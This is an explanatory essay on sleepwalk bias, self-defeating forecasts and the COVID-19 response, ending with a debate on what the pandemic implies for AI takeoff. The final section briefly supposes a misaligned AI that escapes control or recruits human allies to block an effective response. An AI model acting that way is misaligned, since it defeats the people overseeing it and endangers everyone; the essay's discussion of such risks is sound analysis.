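# Sleepwalk bias and the COVID-19 test: do forecasters underestimate how society responds to danger?

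## What sleepwalk bias is and how it could be tested

Sleepwalk bias is the tendency of forecasters to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster. The researcher Stefan Schubert introduced the term in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016), a short post on the online forum LessWrong. He wanted to know whether people who worry about existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, are too pessimistic because they overlook how hard others will work to prevent the worst. The COVID-19 pandemic later became the main test case for the idea.

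A society sleepwalks when it fails to act against a disaster it could have foreseen. Sleepwalk bias is the tendency to expect this more often than it happens. Schubert thinks people on average have this bias, though he doesn't deny that societies sometimes sleepwalk.

Schubert briefly cites Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to act in time to head off a bloody revolution, and other forecasters' predictions of environmental disasters and resource shortages. He also cites the Y2K bug, a fault in programs that stored years as two digits and so might confuse 2000 with 1900, which many people feared in the late 1990s. He writes that most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked with determination and ingenuity to prevent it.

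He proposes two causes. The first is that it is easier to extend an existing trend than to work out how people will react to the trend and change it. The second is that speakers confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction in the strict sense is what a person would bet on, all things considered, whereas a warning describes what will happen unless people act. A warning that listeners take for a prediction looks far too gloomy afterwards. If this confusion is the only cause, the forecaster may have made no mistake.

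### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 10% chance if people do act. Write *a* for the chance that they act. The overall risk is then

0.6 × (1 − *a*) + 0.1 × *a* = 0.6 − 0.5*a*.

A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that people will act puts the risk at 50%, while one who thinks the chance is 80% puts it at 20%. They agree about the danger and how much action would reduce it, so the 30-point gap comes entirely from how likely they think people are to act. If 80% is right, the forecaster who said 50% has shown sleepwalk bias. Both could still give the same warning that the risk is 60% unless people act.

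How much the bias matters depends on how well action works. If action would only lower the risk from 60% to 55%, the same two forecasters would arrive at 59% and 56%, so a large mistake about human effort would barely change the forecast. Someone can therefore accept that forecasters underestimate the response to a danger and remain about as worried as before, because they don't expect an adequate response, meaning one that is early, strong and well-aimed enough to prevent the disaster.

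Forecasts of disaster often change how people act, which can make the forecasts self-defeating, meaning less likely to come true. The sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern in 1936. For example, according to Econlib, an online economics library, warnings that population growth would lead to mass starvation helped to spur the advances in farming that made starvation unlikely.

If, with the same invented numbers, the chance that people act equals the published forecast *q*, a more alarming forecast produces more action, and the risk becomes 0.6 − 0.5*q*. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the risk falls to 30%. If the forecaster then corrects the figure to 30%, people relax and the risk rises to 45%. Publishing 45% brings it down to 37.5%. Each correction overshoots by half as much as the one before, so the forecasts converge on 40%, the solution of *q* = 0.6 − 0.5*q*. Only a forecast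 of 40% matches the risk after people have reacted to it.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's post, presents this as something of a paradox, since each published forecast changes the risk it describes. A reader commented that there is usually no paradox, because if the true risk varies continuously with the published one, the two must agree for at least one value. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, had made this argument for social science in 1954 using a theorem from topology. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, restated the result that for most self-defeating public predictions, at least one correct prediction exists in principle. More recently, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* showed that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately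 and efficiently, however the predictions affect the outcome.

Continuity does matter for the version with a single published number. Suppose everyone acts when the forecast is 50% or higher and nobody acts otherwise. If any forecast of at least 50% leads to a risk of 10%, and any lower forecast leads to a risk of 60%, then no published forecast can match the risk it produces.

An accurate forecast may also be less useful than a wrong one. In the example with the continuous response, the forecaster who publishes 60% is off by 30 points, but the risk ends up at 30%, compared with 40% after the accurate forecast. Schubert thinks this may be why people predict disasters rather than warn of them. Everyone knows that some action will follow, so a warning about what would happen without any action alarms fewer listeners than a flat prediction of disaster. The essay on self-defeating predictions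 offers the same explanation for its claim that climate scientists are often more dramatic in the popular media than in their papers. It cites no data on this, so the explanation is best treated as a plausible guess.

The essay recommends conditional predictions, with one figure for the risk if society does not respond and another for the risk if it does. In the invented case these would be 60% and 10%. People's reactions to the announcement do not make either figure false, and combining the two with an estimate of how likely a response is would give an overall prediction. Separate estimates would also show where two forecasters disagree. The essay suggests that some of the wide disagreement about the risks of AI arises because one person assumes heavy spending on safety or strict regulation, without saying so, and another assumes neither.

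### How far the claim reaches

Schubert concludes that sleepwalk bias is a reason to be somewhat less worried about existential risk, though other reasons can outweigh it. He thinks it would not be surprising if people who study existential risk had this common bias, but they have also thought about these matters a great deal and may have overcome it, or even overcorrected. He also argues that working less on existential risks because of the bias would be dangerous, given the stakes and how little attention these risks receive. Optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating. With the numbers above, if a forecaster publishes a reassuring estimate of 10%, the resulting risk is 55%.

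After readers had sent in counterexamples, Schubert added a list of conditions under which real sleepwalking is more likely:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
2. It is unclear whether the catastrophe will occur, or the people who would have to act cannot easily observe it. He names the 2008 financial crisis and, possibly, AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work).
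3. People can observe the danger, but it is not salient enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns. His example is climate change.
4. There are conflicts that are hard to overcome, as in the First World War, or a free-riding problem, in which each party leaves the costly work to others. Climate change appears here again.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

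Schubert groups speed, observability and, in a way, salience as factors that affect whether people notice the disaster in time. Conflict and technical difficulty affect whether people can act once they have identified the problem. Technical difficulty fits the word "sleepwalking" least well, because people may work hard and still fail if the problem is too difficult. In the worked example, a more difficult problem would raise the 10% risk that remains after action without changing the chance of action. Forecasters who expected such a failure would not have underestimated anyone's effort.

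Schubert suspects that forecasters do not distinguish enough between dangers where sleepwalking is plausible and those where it is not, so that predicted sleepwalking varies less from case to case than actual sleepwalking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people have a 90% chance of acting against a slow, visible danger and a 30% chance of acting against a sudden, obscure one, and that forecasters assume 40% for both. They underestimate the chance of action by 50 percentage points for the slow danger and overestimate it by 10 for the sudden one. On average they are too pessimistic about how people respond, as Schubert claims, but they are too optimistic about the response to the sudden danger.

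If the guess is right, it would be a mistake to reduce every forecast of doom by a fixed amount, because the average error, even if measured well, would be little help in judging a danger that meets several of the five conditions. Schubert recommends modeling the likely amount of sleepwalking separately for each existential risk, which is harder than applying a general correction.

### Adams's law and the younger sibling syndrome

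One reader connected the post with the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law of slow-moving disasters", which says that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow disaster it can see coming. Adams's examples were the famines Thomas Malthus supposedly predicted, nuclear war, the end of oil and the American debt. Schubert replied that his own claim was different. Adams predicts what will happen, all things considered, so a single disaster that people saw coming and did not avoid would refute him. Tobacco is a fair candidate, since deaths from smoking went on rising worldwide for decades after the danger was well known. Such cases don't refute Schubert's claim, which is even compatible with people being too optimistic about existential risk overall, if other considerations outweigh sleepwalk bias.

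Commenters also raised objections to Adams's examples that apply to any list of this kind. One wrote that Malthus had said food would run out if population grew without limit, a conditional claim that isn't proved false when the condition isn't met. Another doubted that the Cold War showed people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it, since there were several close brushes with a nuclear launch before the Soviet Union surprised everyone by collapsing peacefully. A third noted that Adams had cited a shrinking deficit as evidence about the debt, which was still growing.

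Sleepwalk bias more closely resembles what the social theorist Jon Elster calls the younger sibling syndrome in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007). Elster takes the name from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's remark that people spontaneously view others as younger siblings (Merleau-Ponty wrote "younger brother"). People do not readily credit others with the capacity for deliberation that they recognize in themselves.

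Elster's leading example is the hog cycle. Farmers must decide a year ahead how many hogs to raise. When the price is high, each farmer expects it to stay high and raises more, tacitly assuming that the other farmers will do what they did last year. The market is oversupplied and the price drops. Each farmer then cuts back, expecting the low price to last, and hogs become scarce. The swings either grow or settle towards an equilibrium, depending on how strongly supply and demand respond to price. If every farmer instead expected the others to reason as he does, they would all expect the equilibrium price, and acting on that expectation would bring it about. The 40% forecast in the worked example would likewise come true if people expected it and acted on it.

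The syndrome is wider than sleepwalk bias, because the people underrated in Elster's cases are often not averting anything. A law against dismissing workers after two years leads employers to offer temporary contracts, and job security falls. Confident supporters of a party stay at home on polling day, and the party loses. In these cases, as in sleepwalk bias, people picture others as carrying on mechanically. This gives more substance to Schubert's first cause, because it suggests why forecasters extend a trend even when the people behind it have strong reasons to change course. In *Crises reveal centralisation* (2023), Schubert later treated the syndrome and sleepwalk bias as one idea and applied it to how governments might react to AI.

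Still, intelligent people can fail to avoid disaster. Elster separates the younger sibling cases, which may end once people understand them, from cases such as overfishing and overgrazing, in which each person gains by carrying on regardless of what the others do. Foresight does not change behaviour in the second kind of case, so a forecaster who expects clever, well-informed fishing crews to empty the sea is not necessarily underestimating them. These cases involve the free-riding in Schubert's fourth condition, which limits how optimistic we can be on the grounds that other people plan ahead.

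Forecasters also do not all err in the same direction. In a March 2020 discussion of sleepwalk bias that Schubert later quoted, an economist friend of his said that economists often make the opposite error, because in many of their models "people fully incorporate the future". If so, the direction of the error depends partly on the forecaster's method, since methods that hold behaviour fixed will tend to miss the response to danger and methods that assume perfect foresight will tend to exaggerate it.

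### Counterexamples and a fair test

The readers cited famous failures as counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month to settle the July 1914 crisis and did not. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, but the crew did not fill the lifeboats, which were too few anyway. Before 2008, traders took risks because they believed the monetary authorities knew how to prevent a serious recession. A separate comment cited climate change as a disaster that has happened despite the warnings.

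Schubert answered that he could not tell whether the commenter who had listed the historical cases meant them as instances of sleepwalking or as errors of prediction. His claim concerns the average error of forecasters, so a disaster that people walked into does not refute it. One also has to know what forecasters had expected, and there are four possibilities:

| | People acted strongly | People did little |
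|---|---|---|
| **Forecasters expected little action** | Sleepwalk bias | Correct forecast of sleepwalking |
| **Forecasters expected strong action** | Correct forecast of a response | The opposite error |

July 1914 belongs in the bottom right if informed people at the time expected the diplomats to succeed. The commenter supposes they did, but cites no forecast from that summer. The 2008 crisis fits better there, at least in the commenter's account, because misplaced trust in the authorities helped make traders reckless. It would then also be an optimistic prediction that defeated itself. The *Titanic* is harder to place. It had too few lifeboats because people misjudged the danger, and boats left half-empty because the response, when it came, was badly carried out.

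People could have done more about climate change than forecasters expected and still too little to prevent serious harm, so the size of the response and its adequacy need separate treatment. The essay on self-defeating predictions argues that the direst forecasts will probably not come true, largely because they prompted investment in green technology and regulation. But when another reader asked whether the disaster had in fact happened, the reader was told that it is under way, with signs including damage to coral reefs and a slowing of the North Atlantic circulation.

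Schubert's reply is sound, but evidence could still refute his claim. If cases in the bottom right of the table turned out to be as common and as large as those in the top left, there would be no sleepwalk bias. His own examples need the same scrutiny as the readers'. They are also ambiguous, because when a predicted disaster fails to arrive, people may have worked harder to prevent it than the forecaster expected, or the danger may have been smaller than the forecaster thought. One commenter suspected the second explanation applied to Adams's list, and asked how many of the scares on it could really have become disasters.

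The worked example shows that these explanations are hard to tell apart from only the forecast and the true risk. A forecaster says 50% and the true risk was 20%. The forecaster may have shown sleepwalk bias, putting the chance of action at 20% when it was 80%. Or the forecaster may have been right about the 20% chance of action but overestimated the danger without action, putting it at 60% when it was 22.5%. Y2K could be explained either way, and the fact that the computers kept working does not show which explanation is right.

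The most serious objection in the thread came from a reader who could think of disasters that people had averted and others that had happened despite warnings. The reader concluded that only a representative sample of past predictions and warnings could settle the matter, but said it would be hard to gather. Memorable cases are a poor substitute because people remember both absurd prophecies that failed and great catastrophes that nobody stopped, and there is no reason to expect them to remember each in proportion to how often it happens.

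For a fair test, researchers would have to choose forecasts by a rule that doesn't depend on how things turned out. They would need to separate warnings from predictions, and to find forecasts that state both how likely the disaster was and what people were expected to do. They would then have to measure what people did, which is difficult when a response is spread over decades and many countries. For tobacco, for example, the result depends on whether they look at rich countries, where smoking deaths began to fall, or at the whole world. Even a good sample would provide only indirect evidence about existential risk, since it could not include a case in which humanity had died out.

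## COVID-19 forecasts and the response they missed

COVID-19 is a better test of sleepwalk bias than most of the historical cases, because people wrote down dated forecasts in early 2020 and much of the first response came within weeks. In June 2020, the LessWrong post *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (existential risks) compared some of these forecasts with what had happened. Like many others on the forum, its author had expected governments to prepare badly and react slowly, and thought that most of them had. But the author was surprised by how strongly governments and ordinary people reacted once the danger was clear.

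The author called this the Morituri Nolumus Mori (MNM) effect, after a line in Terry Pratchett's novel *The Last Hero* that means "we who are about to die don't want to". They claimed that when danger is close, governments and ordinary people reliably react more forcefully than many forecasters expected, but can't keep this up once the threat recedes. The effect depends partly on forecasts, so if everyone had expected the lockdowns, there would have been no MNM effect, however strict the lockdowns were. It is narrower than sleepwalk bias because it covers only late, reactive effort. The author thought planning had been as weak as people expected.

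### The recorded forecasts

The most extreme forecast in the collection came from Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong. On 1 March 2020, in a thread titled *What will be the big picture implications of the coronavirus*, he wrote that the world would probably lose 2.5–10% of its population, or 190–760 million people. He assumed that about half the world would catch the virus and that 10–20% of those infected would need a hospital. He thought most of these patients would die because the hospitals would be full, and he got his range by assuming that between half and all of them would. When another user asked if he would bet on this, he said he had written it in a hurry but still thought a toll above 2.5% was more likely than not.

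The actual death toll was far lower. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *World Health Statistics 2026* that there were 22.1 million excess deaths, or deaths above what past trends would suggest, from 2020 to 2023. Even Dai's lowest figure is almost nine times that total. Countries officially reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths. A separate analysis, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, puts excess deaths in 2021, the worst year, at 9.97 million, close to WHO's 10.4 million.

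Much of this error was medical. Early data suggested that 10–20% of infected people would need a hospital, but Imperial College London later estimated 4.4%, and the MNM post subsequently put the figure at about 2.3% for the UK. The post estimated that about 2% of infected people would die if hospitals could not cope at all, compared with the 20% implied by the early data. If half the world were infected and 2% of them died, the toll would be about 76 million. Dai's first forecast, before he widened it to a range, was 380 million. Correcting the death rate therefore shrinks the forecast by a factor of five, and everything else, including distancing, better treatment and vaccines, accounts for a further factor of about 3.4. This crude calculation suggests that misjudging the disease contributed more to the error than misjudging how people would respond.

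The thread still shows some sign of sleepwalk bias. One reader objected that countries could learn from China how to slow the spread. Someone defending the forecast replied that the United States had about 65,000 full-feature ventilators, while some 8.2 million people would need one, even if the cases were spread over a year or two. The 8.2 million figure assumes that half of all Americans would be infected. The person replying allowed for people slowing the epidemic, but not for people preventing most of the infections.

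Forecasts about the response itself don't depend on the hospitalisation rate. On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned readers not to have high hopes if their government "merely copies a few surface features of China policy". The MNM author took him to mean that most countries would fail to suppress the virus unless they imitated China closely, including by forcibly isolating cases. Two months later, countries including New Zealand and Germany had copied parts of the Chinese policy and suppressed their first outbreaks. New Zealand had fewer deaths over 2020 and 2021 than past trends would suggest. But Hanson's forecast is hard to score, because he gave no probability and could reply that the successful countries had copied more than surface features.

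The British government's behavioural advisers made a clearer mistake. According to *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, they were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown to the necessary degree, and this was one reason why the UK delayed. Compliance was then "higher than expected". This is a clear case of sleepwalk bias because the advisers were predicting only behaviour. The mistake was also harmful, because a government that expects people to disobey has less reason to ask anything of them. In mid-March, hundreds of other behavioural scientists signed an open letter challenging the government's reasons for waiting.

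Some experts admitted they were surprised. Tara Kirk Sell, a public health researcher, said on a podcast that she had not had much faith in stay-at-home orders in the United States, but that they had turned out to be possible and seemed to work.

### How common the mistake was

The author chose these forecasts to illustrate a surprise, and did so in June, when it was already clear which ones looked bad. The examples show that some people, including people whose advice mattered, underestimated the response. But they aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common the mistake was.

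Some forecasters avoided this mistake. Readers of Dai's thread doubted his numbers at once, and one asked why the forecasting website Metaculus was so much less pessimistic. The MNM author reports that Metaculus and the superforecasters, a group of people with unusually good forecasting records, consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths. By June the superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of more than 80 million. The author thinks these forecasts were low mainly because of the MNM effect. If so, these forecasters had already allowed for a strong response, and particular communities and advisers had the bias more than forecasters in general did.

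It is less clear that the superforecasters were right, because the author does not say which deaths they were predicting or over what period. The 7.0 million reported deaths are below 10 million, but the 22.1 million excess deaths are more than twice that figure. Judged by excess deaths, the superforecasters were too optimistic, even though they avoided Dai's error.

One commenter on the MNM post described the forum's mistake in a way that closely fits Elster's younger sibling syndrome. The commenter had planned to stay home through the epidemic but expected everyone else to carry on much as usual until the local hospitals were visibly filling up. The commenter said the forum had failed to predict that other people would reach the same conclusions after some delay and stay home too.

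People still disagree about how long that delay was. Critics of LessWrong point to a Morning Consult poll from 24–26 January 2020, in which 37% of Americans were already very concerned about the virus spreading in their country. They add that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned of severe disruption to daily life on 25 February, three days before the forum's most prominent call to prepare. Defenders accuse the critics of using evidence selectively. They cite worried posts from January and note that Dominic Cummings, then a powerful adviser in the British government, credited the wider community with changing his mind about the UK's policy.

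People can be concerned and still not stay at home, so the polls are not conclusive. In an Ipsos poll from late January, 49% of Canadians saw the virus as a threat to the world, but only 16% saw it as a threat to themselves and their families. Still, if the critics are right, the pessimists had evidence that the public was paying attention, which would make their failure to expect a reaction look more like a bias and less like bad luck.

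### Why the reproduction number stayed near 1

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. R0 is the value of R before anyone reacts. The MNM author put R0 at 3–4 for the coronavirus, and R at 0.6–0.8 under the European lockdowns and 0.4 in Wuhan.

Each round of infection multiplies the number of new cases by R, so six rounds multiply it by R⁶. The table starts from 1,000 cases and assumes that R stays constant and that few people are immune.

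| R | Cases multiplied by | New cases in the sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (low end of the R0 estimate) | 729 | 729,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.8 | about 1,770 |
| 0.8 (European lockdowns, upper figure) | 0.26 | about 260 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | about 120 |
| 0.6 (European lockdowns, lower figure) | 0.05 | about 47 |
| 0.4 (Wuhan) | 0.004 | about 4 |

A forecaster who assumes nobody will react and uses an R of 3 will predict about 400 times as many new cases after six rounds of infection as one who expects people to bring R down to 1.1. A mistake about behaviour can therefore ruin an epidemic forecast even when the forecaster understands the virus well.

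In much of the world R stayed surprisingly close to 1 for months. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested that an "unfortunate control system" might be responsible, and the MNM author adopted the idea. When cases rise, people get scared and stay home, so R falls, and when cases fall, they relax and go out, so R rises again. Cases hold steady only when R is 1, so at any other value the news gives people a reason to change what they do, even though nobody is aiming for 1. The author thought this might be the first control system of its kind in a widespread disaster, because it needs a threat that unfolds over months and a public that gets frequent, reliable figures. Governments can also act deliberately to push R lower, as they did in Europe and Wuhan.

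Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, put this kind of feedback into a standard epidemic model. While few people are immune, their assumption amounts to

R = R0 / (1 + (*d*/*c*)^*k*),

where *d* is the number of deaths per day, *c* is the number at which people are cautious enough to halve transmission, and *k* measures how sharply they react. Setting R to 1 gives the level at which deaths settle:

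*d* = *c* × (R0 − 1)^(1/*k*).

If R0 = 3 and *k* = 1, deaths settle at 2*c*. In a population of 10 million where 50 deaths a day halve transmission, deaths level off at about 100 a day. If 5 deaths a day are enough to halve it, they level off at about 10. R is 1 in both cases, but ten times as many people die each day in the first. The control system makes some response very likely, but the number of deaths depends on how many people will tolerate before they change their behaviour.

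How well a response works also depends on how contagious the virus is. The MNM author thought that the same measures would have worked perfectly against a virus with an R0 of 1.5–2 and would clearly have been inadequate against one with an R0 of 8. The formula gives a similar result, even though it includes a stronger public reaction as deaths rise. With *c* at 50, deaths settle at 25 a day for an R0 of 1.5 and at 350 a day for an R0 of 8.

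People die weeks after they catch the virus, so the public reacts to deaths that reflect earlier infections. In the model, this delay makes deaths swing above and below the plateau. Five weeks after an earlier update, the MNM author noted that R in the United States had been oscillating around 1 and seemed to have completed one full cycle.

However, the simple version of the model failed when Weitz and colleagues compared it with phone-based mobility data and deaths in 17 US states. It predicts that people wait until deaths have peaked before moving around more, but in most of the states, though not New York or Washington, they started earlier. The researchers could reproduce this pattern by assuming that people tire of distancing as deaths mount and that lasting changes such as mask-wearing make each contact less risky. This is less reassuring than the MNM effect as its author defined it,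 because the reaction in these states began to fade while the threat was still growing.

Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2020) found broader evidence that R fell towards 1 nearly everywhere. In *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19*, they studied over 20 countries and 25 US states, each with more than 1,000 deaths by late July 2020. Daily deaths at first doubled every two or three days in the worst-hit places. Within 20–30 days of a place's 25th death, growth fell to around zero. They converted growth into R by assuming that people are infectious for five days on average, so that R equals 1 plus five times the daily growth rate. Growth of 30% a day gives an R of 2.5, and zero growth gives an R of 1. They attributed the vast majority of the fall in R to lower transmission, because too few people were immune to explain it.

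Atkeson and colleagues did not claim to know why transmission fell. People may have acted spontaneously to protect themselves, the virus may have spread quickly through the best-connected people and then slowed, or some unknown natural factor may have been at work. Seven of eight major influenza pandemics since the early 1700s had an early peak that disappeared within a few months without much human intervention, and all seven had a second large peak about six months after the first. In the final version of the paper, Atkeson and colleagues (2024) describe a looser pattern than in the 2020 draft. Growth in deaths "fluctuated substantially around 0%", and the differences between places, which the draft had called relatively low, remained large. The choice of places also matters, because the sample excluded any country that had kept deaths under 1,000 by acting early.

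### Voluntary caution and legal orders

If the control system is real, people should have changed their behaviour without being told to. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tested this in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, using phone location data on customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses between March and mid-May 2020. A bad outbreak both frightens customers and prompts stay-at-home orders, so comparing visits before and after an order can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of fear. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared similar businesses in the same commuting area but on different sides of a state or county border. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just over the border in Iowa, were not.

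Visits fell by about 60% overall, and the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of this. Visits began to drop before most orders were in place, and they dropped further where more people had died. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry, as they would if they feared infection. In *Research Update*, Goolsbee and Syverson found effects of about 8% both when states lifted their orders in the summer of 2020 and when some reimposed restrictions that winter.

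The method treats anything that affected both sides of a border equally as voluntary, so if the Illinois order also alarmed people in Iowa, that part of its effect would not be attributed to the law. Visits to shops are also only a rough guide to infections. Other economists, whose work Goolsbee and Syverson discuss, attributed 60% of the fall in US employment to state distancing policies, though they could not rule out that the fall began before the policies did.

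Whether people stayed at home out of fear or because of the law matters little for sleepwalk bias, since both are part of the response. The distinction matters more for whether the response is adequate. In an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Syverson says his findings don't mean that lockdowns are useless. People take precautions until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves, and they don't fully count the risk of infecting others, so even a large voluntary response will tend to be too small. The commenter who had planned to sit out the epidemic made the related point that staying at home protected the person who did it as well as everyone else, and that people may react less strongly to a danger when the useful action mainly benefits others.

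*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) shows how a forecasting method can itself produce something like sleepwalk bias. The researchers fitted four models to deaths in 19 US states and Washington, D.C., from March to July 2020. Transmission stays constant in one model and falls as deaths rise in the other three. The three models with a behavioural response fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places. The constant model underestimated R0 because it could fit a curve that flattened early only with a less contagious virus. It still overestimated how many people would eventually be infected, because its epidemic ends only when it runs out of people to infect. The researchers also proved that, for any given R0, their constant model predicts more infections than a model in which deaths reduce transmission.

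The study left out 31 places, mostly because deaths there were too few or had not yet clearly risen and fallen, so the result may be weaker outside the sample. It still gives a precise version of Schubert's first cause, the habit of extending a trend without working out how people will react to it. It doesn't show how often human forecasters have that habit, but Dai's assumption that half the world would be infected is at least consistent with it.

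### The exchange with Schubert

Schubert commented on the MNM post, agreeing with its main point. He said that he had called this sleepwalk bias and quoted Elster on the younger sibling syndrome. The post's author answered that the two ideas seemed to be mirror images and that the two writers had noticed the same phenomenon independently. The author had touched on several of Schubert's five conditions, such as speed and salience, but not on free-riding.

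Two people noticed the same pattern separately, one of them four years before the pandemic, which is some evidence that the pattern is real. The evidence would be stronger if either had used the pattern to predict what happened in 2020. The author asked Schubert whether he had made any advance predictions, and admitted to only lightly suggesting in mid-March that things might go better than expected. The author did not say outright that the pessimists were wrong until April, when much of the evidence was already available.

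Schubert quoted a forecast from the economist friend who had told him that economists often make the opposite error, and gave none of his own. In the same discussion, on 9 March, the friend had said that the idea of sleepwalk bias led him to expect fairly low mortality in most rich countries, "but only due to drastic measures".

The friend's forecast is better than most of those in the MNM post because it gives both an outcome and the response that would bring it about. The drastic measures came, but mortality is harder to judge because the friend gave no number. In the analysis of 204 countries and territories, estimated excess deaths in high-income countries averaged about 90 per 100,000 people a year across 2020 and 2021, compared with 199 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The high-income rate comes to roughly 0.18% of the population over the two years, which is far below the 2.5–10%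 that Dai had predicted for the world but still a great many deaths. The friend also had a strong hint, since Italy had put about a quarter of its population under lockdown the day before the forecast.

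## Whether the pandemic response is a guide to AI

People who worry about advanced AI have drawn opposite lessons from the pandemic. Some point to February 2020, when most Western governments wasted the warning they had from China, and others to March, when the same governments told whole populations to stay at home. Both groups are right about what happened, but they disagree about which month the arrival of powerful AI would more closely resemble.

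Whether the pandemic response is a guide to AI depends partly on how fast AI advances. Researchers call the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts years and has visible steps, while a fast one happens in days to months with little warning. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well on the whole but is not unambiguously safer.

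### Wasted warnings

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna gave the pessimistic reading in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). A slow takeoff should allow people to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. She argued that the pandemic offered the same opportunities and that most institutions did not take them.

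Governments had dealt with SARS, a related virus that spread far less widely. They learned some useful lessons from it but failed to adapt them to COVID-19, which people could pass on without symptoms. Krakovna thought lessons from weaker AI systems might carry over just as badly to more general ones.

Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China. They could have bought protective equipment and built up testing, but most did neither, even though experts had predicted such an outbreak for years. Krakovna took this as a bad sign for AI, because the precautions were cheap and the danger was tangible and widely recognised.

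Agreement that the virus was dangerous also came late. In March 2020, people were still dismissing it as "just like the flu", so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI. People who dismissed the danger would pass for prudent sceptics and could reject each advance as not being real AI, so there might be no consensus until AGI had arrived. She concluded that, without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

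She called the post fairly speculative, and said in the comments that COVID had changed her view of AI risk only slightly. She also said there that what governments did in 2020, once the threat was apparent, is most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, while how ready they were before 2020 is most relevant to one lasting years. This distinction helps to reconcile the two readings. Although a slow takeoff should give governments more time to prepare, the worst danger would remain a prediction for years, as a coronavirus pandemic did before 2020, and governments handled that stage badly.

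Wei Dai, whose COVID forecast had been far too high, was more pessimistic than Krakovna. He expected AI risk to become politicised, and thought a dangerous AI would easily find human "allies" who would help prevent an effective response. He therefore believed that better institutions would require large reforms of democratic politics. He thought the many people already working on political dysfunction would have found any easy fixes. Dai had been pessimistic before the pandemic, and said it mainly gave him a more detailed picture of how institutions fail.

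### Time and prevention

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who summarised Krakovna's post in a newsletter, agreed that the response to COVID had been worse than it could have been but doubted that we could learn much about AI from it. He pointed out that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but he thought it would be fast enough in a slow takeoff, where people would have years to make the important decisions.

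Rough arithmetic supports him. If each infected person infects three others and a round of infection takes five days, cases multiply about 530,000 times in the twelve rounds that fit into two months. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 3% in the same period. Economic output is a poor measure of danger, and AI systems could improve much faster than the economy grows. Still, the same delay does far less harm when the problem grows more slowly. Shah also cautioned that without a distinct crisis, governments might never switch into the emergency mode that made them hurry in March 2020, and that what they did might not be aimed at the risk of extinction.

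He also argued that people can prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, whereas with pandemics they mostly have to limit the damage. Developers can study failures in weaker systems and try to keep them out of stronger ones. Krakovna replied that people can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed that these measures make pandemics less likely but said current technology could not eliminate them.

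This argument makes the strong reaction of March 2020 less relevant to AI, whether as a reason for optimism or for pessimism. Shah wrote that he would be pretty pessimistic if AI safety depended on noticing failures in powerful systems and then quickly mobilising institutions. Governments did more or less that with COVID, so his relative optimism about AI does not depend on how well they did it.

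Shah also noted that humanity had cut COVID deaths to a fraction of what they could have been. A simple extrapolation would be that people will avert the worst effects of AI but suffer some pretty bad ones, short of extinction. He offered this as a reply to those who extrapolate from society's failures, but said he did not accept it himself. The extrapolation calls for caution because preventing any infection is a gain even if millions of others occur, while stopping most of the dangerous AI systems may achieve little if one that escapes control can cause the whole catastrophe.

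Shah at first explained the poor response partly by the novelty of the problems, such as worldwide shortages of supplies, and argued that the underlying causes of misalignment would be more familiar by the time they mattered. Another commenter replied that institutions had also mishandled straightforward, well-understood problems. Shah agreed and edited his comment to say that novelty did not explain the failure. He kept his arguments about time and prevention, but the concession weakens both a little, since more time and familiarity with a problem help only institutions that use them.

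### A strong reaction, badly run

In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says he misjudged how society would respond to COVID. In February 2020 he despaired because society did not seem to be paying attention, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown. He thinks many people repeat the mistake when they picture AGI arriving in today's world, without considering how everyone else will have reacted by then. He expects the response to AGI to be a "dumpster-fire" but also intense, because science fiction has primed the public to fear rogue AI, the press likes to attack technology companies, and he expects much scarier demonstrations of what AI can do.

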